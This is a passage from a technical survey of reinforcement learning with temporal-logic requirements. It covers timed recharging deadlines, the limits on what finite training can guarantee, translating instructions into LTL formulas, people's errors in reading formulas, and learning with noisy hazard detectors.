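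In the first simulation, about one episode in 230 violated the requirement. According to the paper, the robot reached a station in these episodes, but slightly after the window had closed. In the second simulation, about one episode in 21 violated the requirement, and most of these violations were also late arrivals. The paper does not report how late these were, or how often a robot without the correction would have charged on time, so the satisfaction rates have no baseline.

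A late arrival is harmless only if the battery lasts until the robot reaches the charger, and the formula does not include the battery level. With k = 18, a delivery robot that was two steps late would stop one move short of its charger. With k = 15, it would still arrive with two units left. The designer should therefore choose a window shorter than the battery life by at least the expected lateness.

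### What the method takes for granted

The method doesn't require knowing the reward or how the stations will move, but it assumes that the robot can immediately move in any direction, up to a known top speed. The designer also has to know the largest possible disturbance and the top speed of every target. If a station moves faster than the designer assumed, a margin above zero no longer guarantees that the robot can reach it.

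A car that has to turn before it can drive back needs more time than the formula allows. Yüksel and colleagues suggest adding the turning time but leave a full analysis to future work. The formula also uses straight-line distance. The delivery robot's desk is six cells from its charger in a straight line but eight moves away by the safe route, so the designer would have to use the route's length instead.

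All the tests were simulations. *Control of Mobile Robots Using Barrier Functions Under Temporal Logic Specifications* (Srinivasan and Coogan, 2019) showed in experiments that barrier functions can work on physical robots with temporal-logic tasks, but those robots did not learn. *Temporal Logic Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Control Barrier Functions* (Li and Belta, 2019) combined barrier functions with learning. The barrier keeps the robot away from unsafe states and from steps that would make the task impossible. The robot still has to learn from rewards to complete the task, and the logic has no explicit time windows. The newer method also enforces timed visits, which recharging requires.

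### Setting a probability for every episode

If the robot's world is a grid, the designer can ask for a specific probability of success in each training episode. Aksaray, Yazıcıoğlu and Asarkaya (2021), in *Probabilistically Guaranteed Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints During Reinforcement Learning*, assume the designer knows which outcomes each action can have and which are likely. For example, the designer might know that a move succeeds at least nine times in ten, without knowing the exact rate.

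Suppose the robot is d moves from completing its task and has k steps left. Each failed move wastes a step and, by assumption, sets the robot back by at most one more. The robot can therefore afford i failures if d + 2i is no more than k. If a move fails with a probability of at most ε, the chance of finishing on time is at least

Σ C(k, i) εⁱ (1 − ε)ᵏ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to (k − d)/2, rounded down,

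where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the k moves fail. For a charger five moves away and ε = 0.1, this gives 59% with five steps left, 85% with seven and 95% with nine.

Before training, the software removes every action whose worst outcome would push this bound below the target. The robot explores freely among the remaining actions. If none remain, it takes the shortest route to completion. The learner's state must include the robot's cell, its progress and the time left.

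The test used a simulated drone on an 8 × 8 grid. In each episode of 62 steps, it had to pick up a parcel, deliver it to one of two places and return to base, with a time window for each stage. It earned reward for flying over certain cells. With a target of 70%, it completed the task in 85.3% of 400,000 training episodes. Ordinary Q-learning, rewarded only for completing the task, completed it in 35.8%. It eventually found a good route, so the difference reflects failures during training rather than a worse final policy.

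Caution reduced the reward. In another set of runs with the same target, moves really failed 10% of the time, but the designer's assumed failure rate varied:

| Assumed failure rate | Episodes that satisfied the requirement | Average reward in the last 5,000 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 83.9% | 193.9 |
| 15% | 95.5% | 155.5 |
| 20% | 99.0% | 130.6 |

Lin, Yüksel and colleagues (2024), in *Probabilistic Satisfaction of Temporal Logic Constraints in Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Policy-Switching*, avoid most of this loss by using two policies. One heads straight for completion of the task, and the other learns to maximise reward. At the start of each episode, the software picks one at random. It uses the task policy with probability

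target / (lower estimate of the task policy's success rate),

or always if this is more than 1. The lower estimate comes from a confidence interval based on earlier episodes. With a target of 70% and a lower estimate of 95%, the robot follows the task policy in 74% of episodes and is free to pursue reward in the other 26%. When the task policy finishes early, the robot also spends the rest of that episode on reward.

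The reward policy doesn't need the time left or the task's progress as inputs, so it learns on a much smaller set of states. In the simulations, it earned more reward than the 2021 method, and overestimating the failure rate made little difference. The guarantee holds with high confidence rather than certainty, because the success rate is an estimate. It also requires a task policy that can meet the target.

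For recharging, however, it matters how a method uses the permitted failures. Lin and colleagues' robot deliberately ignores the task in some episodes, which may be acceptable for deliveries. If the task is to charge, a 70% target means the robot could run flat in up to 30% of episodes, and somebody would have to fetch it each time. Raising the target to 99% solves this but leaves almost no episodes for pursuing reward. The barrier method suits a battery better because it has no adjustable probability target. It tries to meet the deadline every time and lets the learner use the remaining time.

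### Learning the deadlines from reward

Other methods handle a wider range of timed requirements or robots, but they teach the deadlines through rewards, so the robot can miss a deadline during training.

Jones and colleagues did this early on with STL. In one of their examples, a robot had to visit certain regions every four time units during a mission of 100. The learner remembered its last four positions to tell whether it was on schedule. Remembering positions becomes impractical for long windows. With a window of 18 steps, even the delivery robot's small corridor has billions of possible histories. A counter of the steps since the last charge would be enough to track the recharging deadline.

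Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, replace the history with an automaton that has clocks. Their method covers all of STL, and they prove that any policy that earns the maximum total reward of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. Jones and colleagues found that maximising average robustness could work better than maximising the satisfaction probability, especially with little training. Bozkurt and colleagues object that a high average can come from a few very robust runs while many others fail. For a battery, the satisfaction probability is the better aim, because stopping in the middle of the charger one day does not make up for running flat on another.

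Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement learning with timed constraints for robotics motion planning*, use a related logic with time windows and also consider robots that cannot observe their exact position. On a 10 × 10 grid, a robot had to visit one place between steps 10 and 15 and another between steps 25 and 30. The trained policy succeeded about 90% of the time, and the failures came from random errors in movement and sensing. The automaton measures all windows with a single clock, which Wang and colleagues say may be too limited for tasks with independent or overlapping windows. Charging regularly while meeting delivery deadlines is such a task. Their simulated office has a recharging station, but the tested task was to take documents from the printer room to an office.

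*Tractable Reinforcement Learning for Full Class of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (Jagabathula, Sangeerth and Jagtap, 2026) covers robots with more complicated movements, including a wheeled robot that cannot drive sideways. The method first turns the STL formula into a "tube", a region that changes over time. Any robot that stays inside the tube satisfies the formula. The learner receives the current time as an input and earns more reward the farther the robot is inside the tube's boundary. The learner needs no memory of past positions and no model of how the robot moves, and its commands always stay within the motors' limits.

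For recharging, the tube would have to narrow around the charger before each deadline. The designer constructs the tube before training, so this works best if the charger's position is known in advance. Yüksel and colleagues' method can follow a charger whose route is unknown, but only if the robot can move in any direction.

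## What a finite amount of experience can establish

The probability targets for recharging applied to episodes of fixed length. For endless runs, most guarantees hold only if training never stops, but a designer has to stop at some point and would like to know how good the policy is by then. Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) proved in *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* that for most requirements, no finite amount of training can guarantee an answer unless the designer already knows something about the environment.

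### Probably approximately correct

The standard here is called probably approximately correct (PAC) learning, which Leslie Valiant first defined for programs that learn to classify examples. The designer chooses an accuracy ε and a failure probability δ. If both are 0.05, then in at least 95% of training runs the learner must return a policy whose probability of satisfying the requirement is within 5 percentage points of the best possible.

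The designer must also be able to calculate beforehand how many steps of experience are enough, using only ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions. The transition probabilities are not yet known, so the same number of steps must be enough in every environment of that size.

Yang and colleagues proved that an LTL formula is learnable in this sense if and only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies it. "Reach the desk within ten steps" is learnable. G ¬hazard and F goal are not, because a robot that has avoided the hazard so far may still enter it later, and one that has not reached the goal may still do so. In Manna and Pnueli's classification, the learnable formulas are those that are both safety and guarantee properties. None of the main robot mission patterns is among them. "Answer every call within k steps" is not learnable either, because new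 calls can keep coming for ever.

### Two lobbies that look the same

A robot in a lobby with two levers must pull one of them at every step. In lobby A, each pull of the left lever has a probability p of letting the robot through to the desk, and each pull of the right lever has the same probability of tipping it into the stairwell. In lobby B, the levers are reversed. Most pulls do nothing. Once the robot is at the desk or in the stairwell, it stays there.

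A robot that always pulls the correct lever satisfies both F goal and G ¬hazard with probability 1, however small p is, because it can keep pulling until the lever works. A robot that always pulls the wrong lever violates both with probability 1. Any policy's satisfaction probabilities in the two lobbies add up to 1, so no policy can be within 5 percentage points of the best achievable probability in both lobbies.

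Until the learner sees a rare transition, its experience is the same in both lobbies. It can only guess, and in at least one lobby it guesses wrong at least half the time. If p is one in a million, the probability of seeing no rare transition in 100,000 pulls is 0.999999^100,000, or about 90%. The learner therefore fails at least 45% of the time in one of the lobbies.

To bring the failure probability down to δ, the learner needs at least

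ln(2δ) / ln(1 − p)

pulls. For δ = 0.05 this is 2.3 million pulls if p is one in a million and 2.3 billion if p is one in a billion. Since the designer doesn't know p, no number is safe.

Yang and colleagues extend this argument to every formula that cannot always be decided within a fixed number of steps. For each such formula, some pattern of behaviour can repeat any number of times and the verdict can still change afterwards. A robot that circles the corridor satisfies G ¬hazard, for example, but it could fall after any number of laps. The researchers build a pair of environments around such a loop, with a rare transition that leads either to a region where the loop continues for ever or to one where the verdict changes. The proof holds even if the learner can try any action in any state without having to travel there first. At about the same time, Alur and colleagues independently proved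 the weaker result that at least one safety property is not learnable.

### Fifteen algorithms in the lobby

Yang and colleagues also tested 15 existing algorithms, which combined five ways of turning a formula into rewards with three ways of learning from them. The five included Hahn and colleagues' method and Bozkurt and colleagues' method, which uses two discount factors. One test environment was essentially the lobby, with p between 0.1 and 0.001 and up to 100,000 samples. For each setting, the researchers repeated the training many times and measured how often the learned policy's satisfaction probability came within 0.1 of the best possible.

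For every value of p, this share rose from 0 towards 1 as the number of samples increased, but the algorithms needed more samples to reach 90% when p was smaller. The theorem's minimum for 90% is 16 samples at p = 0.1 and about 1,600 at p = 0.001. The required number also depended on the transition probabilities in a grid world where moves often failed.

The proof doesn't depend on the curves, but they illustrate the designer's problem. All the algorithms eventually learned the task. A designer who has trained a robot for 10,000 steps without knowing p can't tell which curve applies to the robot, and so can't tell whether it has learned the task yet.

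### Requirements with a last step

Suppose the robot only has to avoid the stairwell for its first 1,000 pulls, and the learner's probability of success only has to be within 5 percentage points of the best possible. If p is one in a million, even the wrong lever causes a fall in only 0.1% of runs, so either lever is acceptable. The choice matters only if p is above about one in 20,000, and then 58,000 training pulls are enough to see a rare transition with 95% probability. The designer can calculate this number of pulls without knowing p.

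This is why finite horizons restore the guarantee. A transition is either common enough to show up in training or too rare to matter before the run ends. Yang and colleagues learn such a formula on the product, using an existing algorithm for tasks with H steps. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a survey, the experience needed for tasks of this kind grows in proportion to

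(number of states) × (number of actions) × H³ / ε²,

apart from logarithmic factors. Doubling the horizon therefore takes eight times as much experience. The states here are those of the product, and in the worst case the size of the automaton grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula.

Tests of a finished policy have the same limitation. If the robot passes a spot 100,000 times without falling, the designer can be 95% confident that the risk of falling is at most 3 in 100,000 per pass. This limits the total risk to 3% for a job with 1,000 passes, but gives no useful limit for a patrol that never ends.

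### Scores that settle early

In 2021 Yang and colleagues conjectured that the discounted rewards used to approximate LTL are learnable at any fixed discount factor. *Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) proves this for the rewards of Bozkurt and colleagues, using a condition called uniform continuity that can be applied to any way of scoring a run. A score is uniformly continuous if for every ε > 0 there is a number of steps H such that any two runs that share their first H steps have scores within ε of each other.

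Satisfaction of G ¬hazard does not meet this condition. A run that never falls scores 1, while a run that is identical for a million steps and then falls scores 0. If the robot instead earns a single reward of 1 on arrival, discounted by γ per step, two runs that agree for H steps without an arrival can differ by at most γᴴ. With γ = 0.99, this bound falls below ε = 0.01 at H = 459. With γ = 0.99999, the larger discount factor in the nursery experiment, it takes about 460,000 steps.

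The proof cuts every run off at step H, treats the robot's entire history up to then as its state, and applies the same finite-horizon algorithm as before. This shows that a bounded number of samples is enough, but there are far too many possible histories for the method to be practical. The condition is sufficient but not necessary. A second version of the theorem covers any score that a program can calculate to any desired accuracy from a finite part of the run, and guarantees that the learning algorithm is computable.

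Reward machines also meet the condition, as does geometric LTL, a logic that Littman and colleagues proposed in 2017. In geometric LTL, each temporal operator expires after a random time. For example, F with a parameter of 0.1 has a one-in-ten chance of expiring at each step, and the robot must reach the desk first. The eight-move route through the south lane would get it there soon enough a little less than half the time.

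All these guarantees apply to the new score, not to the original requirement. In the lobby, with p at one in a million and γ = 0.99999, a robot that always pulls the correct lever is certain to reach the desk, but it scores only 0.09 because it usually arrives so late. A robot that always pulls the wrong lever scores 0. A learner guaranteed to be accurate to within 0.1 may therefore return either policy.

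### Knowing how long to watch

Other researchers keep the original requirement but ask for one more fact about the environment. Perez, Somenzi and Trivedi (2023), in *A PAC Learning Algorithm for LTL and Omega-Regular Objectives in MDPs*, use the recurrence time. Under a fixed policy, every run eventually enters a set of states that it never leaves, and it keeps revisiting every state in that set. For the delivery robot, this set could be the bottom of the stairs, or a patrol route between the charger and the desk. The recurrence time T is the number of steps after which, with probability at least 1 − ε, the run has visited every state in such a set twice. If this number varies between policies, T is the largest. A run of T steps therefore usually shows what the robot would keep doing forever.

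Their algorithm, ω-PAC, takes T as an input and builds a model of the environment:

1. It counts how often it has tried each action in each state. Until the count reaches a number k, the model assumes that the action leads straight to success.
2. It calculates the best policy in this model, follows it for T steps from the start and updates the counts.
3. It stops once it has tried every action k times in all the states that the policy can reach within T steps.

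The optimistic assumption in the first step makes the robot seek out unfamiliar actions. With probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's satisfaction probability is within 6ε of the best. The number of steps needed is polynomial in the numbers of states and actions, T, 1/ε and 1/δ.

A polynomial number of tries can still be large. In one test, a robot on a small grid had to keep visiting two places and avoid a trap. The product had 12 states and four actions, T was 19, ε was 0.05 and δ was 0.1. The formula for k then gives about 71 million tries of every action in every state, and guarantees only that the policy is within 30 percentage points of the best. The program took about 40 minutes, and every policy that Perez and colleagues observed was optimal. In a second test, a much smaller k was usually enough, so the formula seems to greatly overestimate the tries needed.

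The designer also has to get T from somewhere. Perez and colleagues give an upper limit based on p_min, the smallest transition probability above zero:

T ≤ 2|S| · ln(ε/2) / ln(1 − p_min^|S|),

where |S| is the number of states. For the corridor's 17 cells, with a p_min of 0.1 and ε = 0.05, the limit is about 10¹⁹ steps. The true value is around 400. It comes from a policy that circles both lanes, passing the stairs once per lap, until the robot falls. A designer who knows the building well could supply a much better figure than the formula does.

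### Knowing the rarest transition

A learner that knows p_min, a lower bound on the probability of every possible outcome, can tell when to stop looking for a transition. If p_min is 0.1 and an action can make the robot slide, the chance of seeing no slide in 66 tries is below one in a thousand. The learner can therefore work out the transition graph, which lists the possible results of each action without their probabilities.

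*Regret-Free Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Logic Specifications* (Majumdar, Salamati and Soudjani, 2024) uses the graph to turn any LTL requirement into a reach-avoid problem. Its software finds the parts of the product where the robot can stay for ever and satisfy the formula, and the parts where it would be stuck without satisfying it. The robot then only has to learn how to reach the first kind and avoid the second.

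Their guarantee concerns regret, the difference between the best satisfaction probability and that of the current policy, added up over all training episodes. With high confidence, the total after K episodes grows roughly as √K, so the average per episode shrinks towards zero. The designer can calculate a bound on this average and stop training when the bound is low enough. But a low average doesn't rule out a bad policy in a particular episode, and Palasamudram and colleagues object that a learner with this guarantee may keep producing imperfect policies forever.

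In a simulated grid with 17 states, the average regret dropped very quickly. In a smaller grid, it dropped much faster than with ω-PAC, which doesn't use its data on an action until it has tried that action k times. Majumdar and colleagues assumed in these tests that the learner already knew the graph. Learning the graph can be the hard part, because some states may be reachable only through a chain of rare transitions. For the corridor, where every cell is easy to reach, the paper's general bound on the number of steps needed to learn the graph is above 10⁷⁰.

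This difficulty disappears if a simulator can start from any state. *Policy Optimization with Linear Temporal Logic Constraints* (2022) assumes such a simulator and a known lower bound on the transition probabilities. It guarantees a policy that is close to the best in both satisfaction probability and cost, although the number of samples also depends on other properties of the environment, including how quickly the robot's long-run behaviour settles. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025) also assumes such a simulator. It proves a near-optimal bound on the number of samples for "infinitely often" requirements with one added constraint, and leaves more general requirements, including all of LTL, for future work.

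### Knowing the graph or the distance

A designer who already knows the whole graph can see which lever in the lobby leads to the desk. More generally, the graph alone determines whether any policy can satisfy a formula with probability 1, and software can calculate such a policy, if one exists, without any training.

The graph is not enough when the best policy succeeds only some of the time. Suppose each lever can lead to either place, but one leads to the desk with probability 2/3 and the other with probability 1/3. The better lever then succeeds only two times in three. Swapping the levers doesn't change the graph, so the learner can't use it to tell which lever is better and again has to wait for rare transitions. An early PAC algorithm for LTL, which Fu and Topcu published in 2014, therefore uses both the graph and the time the environment takes to settle into a steady state.

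For requirements like F goal, another useful quantity is the expected conditional distance, the average number of steps the robot takes to reach the goal in runs that reach it. If this average is D, at most a fraction ε of successful runs can take longer than D/ε steps. The learner can ignore those longer runs and treat the task as having a fixed horizon. With an average of eight steps and ε = 0.05, a horizon of 160 steps is enough.

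*PAC Learning in Turn-Based Stochastic Games with Reachability Objectives* (Asadi, Chatterjee and Kebis, 2026) extends this idea to two players who take turns, one trying to reach the goal and the other trying to prevent it. Each player has its own learning algorithm and sees the state only on its own turn. If both know the expected distance, they find nearly optimal strategies in a polynomial number of samples. However, they have to cooperate during training, because a learner could not learn how to win a real game from an opponent that always let it reach the goal immediately.

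The next table shows what each kind of knowledge means in the lobby when p is one in a million and ε is 0.05.

| What the designer knows or fixes | In the lobby | What a bounded number of samples can guarantee |
|---|---|---|
| A horizon | 1,000 pulls, for example | Near-best results up to the horizon |
| A discount factor | 0.99999, for example | A near-best discounted score |
| The transition graph | Which lever leads to the desk | Success with probability 1, where possible; no samples needed |
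| The smallest transition probability | One in a million | Near-best results for any LTL formula |
| The recurrence time | About 3 million steps | Near-best results for any LTL formula |
| The expected distance to the goal | 1 million steps | A near-best chance of reaching the goal |

The designer can choose the first two freely, but they change the task the robot learns. The other four leave the requirement unchanged, but each gives the learner information about the rare transition that it would otherwise have to discover. If a value is wrong, the guarantee no longer holds. For example, if the designer wrongly declares that no transition is rarer than one in a thousand, the learner may stop after a few thousand pulls and conclude that neither lever does anything.

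### Guessing the missing number

Palasamudram and colleagues avoid this risk by never settling on a value. Their staged algorithm assumes a smallest probability of 1/2 in the first stage, 1/4 in the second, 1/8 in the third and so on. If the true value is one in a million, the assumption is correct from stage 20 onwards, though the learner can't determine which stage that is.

In the experiments, the algorithm ran ten times on each of nine standard benchmarks. The policies usually stopped improving by stage 2. In one benchmark described in detail, the algorithm's upper and lower bounds on the satisfaction probability only began to converge around stage 16, so the robot had an optimal policy long before the algorithm could show that it was close to optimal. For the corridor, the paper's worst-case formula allows the best and second-best policies to be so close that the learner might not distinguish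 them until stage 769.

An earlier algorithm by Ashok and colleagues shows the designer a similar gap. It runs for as long as the designer allows, then returns a policy and a bound on that policy's error. In the worst case, the bound is 1, which means the policy could be as bad as possible.

### What remains possible

The theorem rules out a guarantee that covers every environment, including ones designed to mislead the learner, but it does not imply that good policies are rare. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* describes experiments on several common environments with difficult LTL tasks, in which Q-learning learned faster with a new reward scheme than with earlier ones. In a building where everything that matters happens fairly often, a few thousand episodes may well be enough, though the designer can't infer this from the number of episodes alone.

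The theorem also does not limit what a designer can enforce with a known model, for example by using a shield for G ¬hazard. The problem of the two lobbies does apply to a shield that learns its model from data. If the designer knows that the floor beside the stairs can be slippery, the model should keep the possibility of sliding even after 100,000 safe passes.

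## From a sentence and a sensor reading to a formula

A proof that a robot satisfies G ¬hazard establishes only that formula, and it assumes that the robot can tell when *hazard* is true. If the formula doesn't mean what its author intended, or if a detector misses a hazard, the robot can fall even though the proof is correct.

### Turning an instruction into a formula

Most people who give instructions to robots can't write LTL. Many recent tools for translating instructions into LTL use large language models that run in a data centre, which a robot in a mine can't always reach. Schön and colleagues, at ETH Zürich, built a translator small enough to run on the robot. It uses a classifier with 421 million parameters to answer multiple-choice questions about the instruction, and a fixed program turns the answers into a formula.

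Four questions are enough to turn "go to the desk and never enter the stairwell" into a formula: whether the instruction requires a visit, to which place, whether it forbids a place, and which one. The answers give F goal ∧ G ¬hazard, where goal is the desk and hazard is the stairwell.

The questions come from a library of nine patterns. Seven have a counterpart in the catalogue of robot missions, such as patrolling, avoiding a place or reacting to an event. The other two are "stay" (G a) and "reach and stay" (F G a). "Reach and stay" is a persistence property, a class that the mission catalogue does not include. A pattern can contain a series of steps. To deliver an object, for example, the robot must go to one place, pick the object up and put it down at another. If an instruction contains several patterns, the program joins their formulas with "and".

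The one-pass version of the translator reads the instruction once and answers all the questions together. The classifier can choose only from the listed options, so the output is always a valid formula, though not always the right one. If it finds no pattern in the instruction, it outputs "true", which every run satisfies, including one in which the robot stays idle.

Some instructions nest one pattern inside another in a way that no list of questions anticipates. For these, Schön and colleagues provide a fallback, the level-by-level translator, which builds the formula from the outside in. At each step, it chooses a symbol for every empty position. "Whenever your battery is low, stay out of the room until you reach the charger" takes five steps:

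1. G (…)
2. G (… → …)
3. G (low → (… U …))
4. G (low → ((¬ …) U charger))
5. G (low → ((¬answer) U charger))

A wrong choice at one level carries over to the levels below. The translator stops after at most 16 levels because it is allowed to choose only propositions at the 16th.

### How often the formula is right

The researchers used three test sets and counted a translation as correct if it was logically equivalent to the intended formula. The first has 678 instructions for a robot that visits places, carries objects and takes photos. The second has 1,992 sentences about colours, and none of their formulas has the same structure as a formula in the training data. The third has 599 commands for a mine rover. The next table compares the translator with the most accurate small language model the researchers trained for the same task, and with two large models that run in data centres. The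 times are for a Raspberry Pi 5, a small, cheap computer.

| | Robot instructions | New formula structures | Mine rover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version used | One-pass | Level-by-level | One-pass |
| Accuracy | 80.0% | 66.3% | 95.4% |
| Small language model | 80.1% | 52.2% | 83.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.0% | 74.0% | 97.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 88.5% | 73.3% | 96.2% |
| Seconds per instruction | 0.87 | 7.47 | 1.31 |
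| Seconds, small language model | 2.24 | 1.90 | 6.37 |

The one-pass version also used about a fifth to a third of the small language model's energy, while the level-by-level version used about four times as much. On a laptop, the one-pass version took about 0.06 seconds.

The researchers designed the questions for the first test set after looking at its formulas, which could have inflated the result. They therefore measured accuracy on the 452 pairs they had never used for design decisions. It was 79.1%, so the effect was small, but about one instruction in five still produced a wrong formula.

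The pattern library caused few of these errors, since it can express all but four of the 678 formulas. One exception is G ¬(house₄ ∧ bottle₂), "never pick up bottle 2 at house 4". In another 1.8% of cases, the list of options lacked a proposition that the formula needed, because of typos or inconsistent names in the data. These two causes explain at most about 2.5 of the 20 percentage points, and the rest must come from the classifier's wrong answers.

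Trained only on the sentences supplied with the second dataset, the level-by-level version was 44.1% accurate. In the training run that the researchers examined, 96% of its errors had the wrong arrangement of operators. Adding about 23,500 generated sentences to the training data raised the accuracy to 66.3%.

The rover does better partly because its designers fixed everything it may be asked to do: 36 propositions and eleven families of commands. One family concerns blasting, where the rover has to leave the danger zone within a set number of seconds. LTL has no way of measuring seconds, so a clock on the rover supplies a proposition, *deadline*, that becomes true when time runs out:

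F (explosive ∧ site) ∧ G (explosive → ((¬deadline) U ¬blastzone)).

At 95.4% accuracy, a rover given 50 commands in a shift would follow a wrong formula for about two of them. A language model wrote the test commands by paraphrasing simpler ones, so accuracy on commands from real miners could be lower.

### Checking a formula by eye

People often misread formulas, even people who work with them, so showing the formula to a person before the robot acts on it is a limited safeguard.

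Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022), in *Little Tricky Logic*, first collected questions and common mistakes from 90 students. They then tested three more groups, mostly with questions about simple devices such as a panel with three lights. The table gives the share of wrong answers:

| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers who knew LTL | 11 students thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Put a formula into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |
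| Write a formula for an English sentence | 47% | 28% | 47% |

Writing formulas, which is the designer's job, was about twice as error-prone as reading them. The most common writing mistake was to leave out "always". Some people also wrote (G red) U ¬red. No trace that begins with the red light on can satisfy this formula, because "always red" means the light never goes off. When reading formulas, about half of the 57 students thought φ U ψ can be true even if ψ never happens. Someone who believes this would think (¬hazard) U goal accepts the idle robot.

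Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (2025), in *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic*, describe an online exercise program that turns these mistakes into multiple-choice questions. About 254 users had given 2,261 answers by April 2025, and 23% were wrong. Misplaced assumptions about "always" accounted for 29% of the errors, the largest share. The program creates its wrong options by applying a known misconception to a correct formula. Three of its rules do this to the call-button requirement:

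| Formula | Mistake | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| G (request → F answer) | None | The robot answers every call |
| request → F answer | "Always" is missing | Only a call at moment 0 needs an answer |
| G (request → answer) | "Eventually" is missing | The robot is already in the room at every call |
| F (request → answer) | "Eventually" replaces "always" | Nothing more, once there is a moment without a call |

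Expertise reduces these errors but doesn't remove them. In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues tested 24 people who attended a research symposium on finite-trace logics or, possibly, belonged to attendees' research groups. Of the formulas these people wrote, 34% were wrong, as were 20% of their descriptions of formulas they were given. Students on an embedded-systems course, who were new to temporal logic, got about two thirds of their formulas wrong.

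Someone checking a robot's requirement has to understand the formula and decide whether every run that satisfies it is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave this task to 62 people, most of them recruited from the general public and 13 of them familiar with formal methods. Each participant saw 30 positions in a game of capture the flag on a grid, each with a set of STL constraints. They had to decide whether every plan that met the constraints would win, whether some such plan could lose, or whether no plan could meet them.

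The average score was 45%, compared with 33% for random guessing among the three answers. Participants were usually right when the constraints guaranteed a win but usually wrong when the constraints allowed a loss, which is the case a check is supposed to find. Familiarity with formal methods improved scores somewhat, but the 13 familiar participants were as confident in their wrong answers as in their right ones. Putting the constraints into English or drawing them as a decision tree made no significant difference. A translator that repeats its formula in plain English would therefore be a weak safeguard.

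Siu and colleagues suggest showing example runs alongside the formula. A designer can also have a model checker search for bad examples, such as a run that satisfies the formula even though the robot never answers a request. The checker would find one immediately for F (request → answer). The person then judges a single run instead of imagining all of them, but the designer still has to think of the kinds of bad run to search for.

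### When the detector misses a hazard

Suppose caretakers sometimes open hatches in the corridor floor, and falling into one also counts as *hazard*. The robot detects open hatches with a camera, and a shield blocks any move towards a detected hatch. If the camera misses a hatch, the shield permits the move. If the robot also fails to detect the fall, its automaton still records that G ¬hazard holds.

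Let e be the probability that the camera misses an open hatch in the robot's path, and suppose that the misses are independent. The probability of at least one miss in n encounters is

1 − (1 − e)ⁿ.

| Miss rate per encounter | 10 encounters | 100 encounters | 1,000 encounters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | More than 99.99% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% |

To keep the total risk below 5% over 1,000 encounters, the camera may miss no more than about one hatch in 19,500.

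For F goal, the harmful errors are false detections. If the robot has a 1% chance of mistaking any other cell for the desk and passes seven such cells on its way through the south lane, the automaton moves to *delivered* too early in 6.8% of trips. For the call button, a missed *request* leaves the *pending* flag off, so the requirement seems to hold while somebody is still waiting.

### Learning with uncertain propositions

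*Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (2022) points out that most research on learning from formulas assumes perfect detection. Earlier work on uncertain propositions came mainly from motion planning. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) studies a learner that receives correct rewards during training but must rely on imperfect detectors afterwards.

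Their example is a mining robot that must dig up gold and take it to a depot. It cannot reliably tell gold from pyrite, a worthless mineral that looks similar. One cell contains pyrite, but the robot assigns a 60% probability to gold. The simplest method treats anything above 50% as true, so after one dig in this cell, the automaton moves to "has gold". The robot then sets off for the depot with nothing of value, and every later decision is based on the same mistake.

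A natural improvement is to keep a probability for each automaton state and update it after every dig. This can also fail, because it treats each dig as new evidence. After two digs in the pyrite cell, the robot would be 84% sure that it had gold, and after five digs 99% sure. The correct figure is still 60%, because digging again in the same cell gives no new information about which metal is there.

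Li and colleagues therefore propose a model that estimates the automaton's state directly from the robot's whole history, so that it can learn how the observations depend on one another. They also prove that hiding which propositions are true does not change the best achievable behaviour if the robot can observe the full state of its environment, though it may if the robot cannot. In their experiments, methods that used the task's structure needed less experience to learn and earned more reward.

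The same dependence affects the hatch calculation. If the camera misses a hatch because of its colour, it will probably miss it on a second and third look too. With an independent 1% chance of a miss on each look, the camera would miss only one hatch in a million on all three, but if the errors always occur together, the rate stays at 1%. In that case, however, 1,000 encounters with one hatch are less risky than encounters with 1,000 different hatches, because the camera detects that one hatch either every time or never.

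*Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026) gives each proposition a probability based on the sensor's reading and on how often the proposition is true in the environment. Suppose there is an open hatch ahead at 1% of moments, and the camera detects 99% of open hatches but raises a false alarm at 2% of the other moments. By Bayes' rule, the probability of an open hatch is only 33% when there is an alarm and about one in 9,700 when there isn't. Over 1,000 independent moments without an alarm, the chance that there was an open hatch ahead at least once is still almost 10%.

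The method assumes that the propositions are independent given the sensor readings. Dirt on the lens could violate this assumption by hiding a hatch and the desk at the same time.

### What linear temporal logic cannot express

Some requirements cannot be written as an LTL formula. Manganaris and colleagues note in their survey that automata are strictly more expressive than LTL. For example, a robot might have to send a status signal at every even-numbered step and be free to send it or not at the others. No LTL formula can express this requirement, but an automaton with two states plus a violation state can check it.

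Other requirements are out of reach because an LTL formula judges each run separately. One is that it must always remain possible to stop the robot. Imagine a robot that patrols until somebody presses its stop switch, and another whose switch is broken, so that it always patrols for ever. The endless patrol is a possible run of both robots. If all runs of the first robot satisfy an LTL formula, then so does the only run of the second, and the formula cannot tell them apart. Computation tree logic (CTL), a branching-time logic, can. It adds the symbols A, "on every continuation", and E, "on some continuation", and the requirement becomes

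AG EF stopped,

"from every state that the robot can reach, some continuation leads to a stop".

Probabilities are also missing from LTL. The designer can set a target for the probability of satisfying a whole formula, but may instead want a standard for each situation, such as "whenever the battery is low, the robot has at least a 99% chance of reaching the charger in time". Probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL) can express this:

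P≥1 [G (low → P≥0.99 [(¬empty) U charger])].

The inner part of the formula sets the 99% standard, and the outer part requires it to hold, with probability 1, every time the battery is low. A single target for the whole run works less well because a 1% risk of failure per return adds up over many returns.

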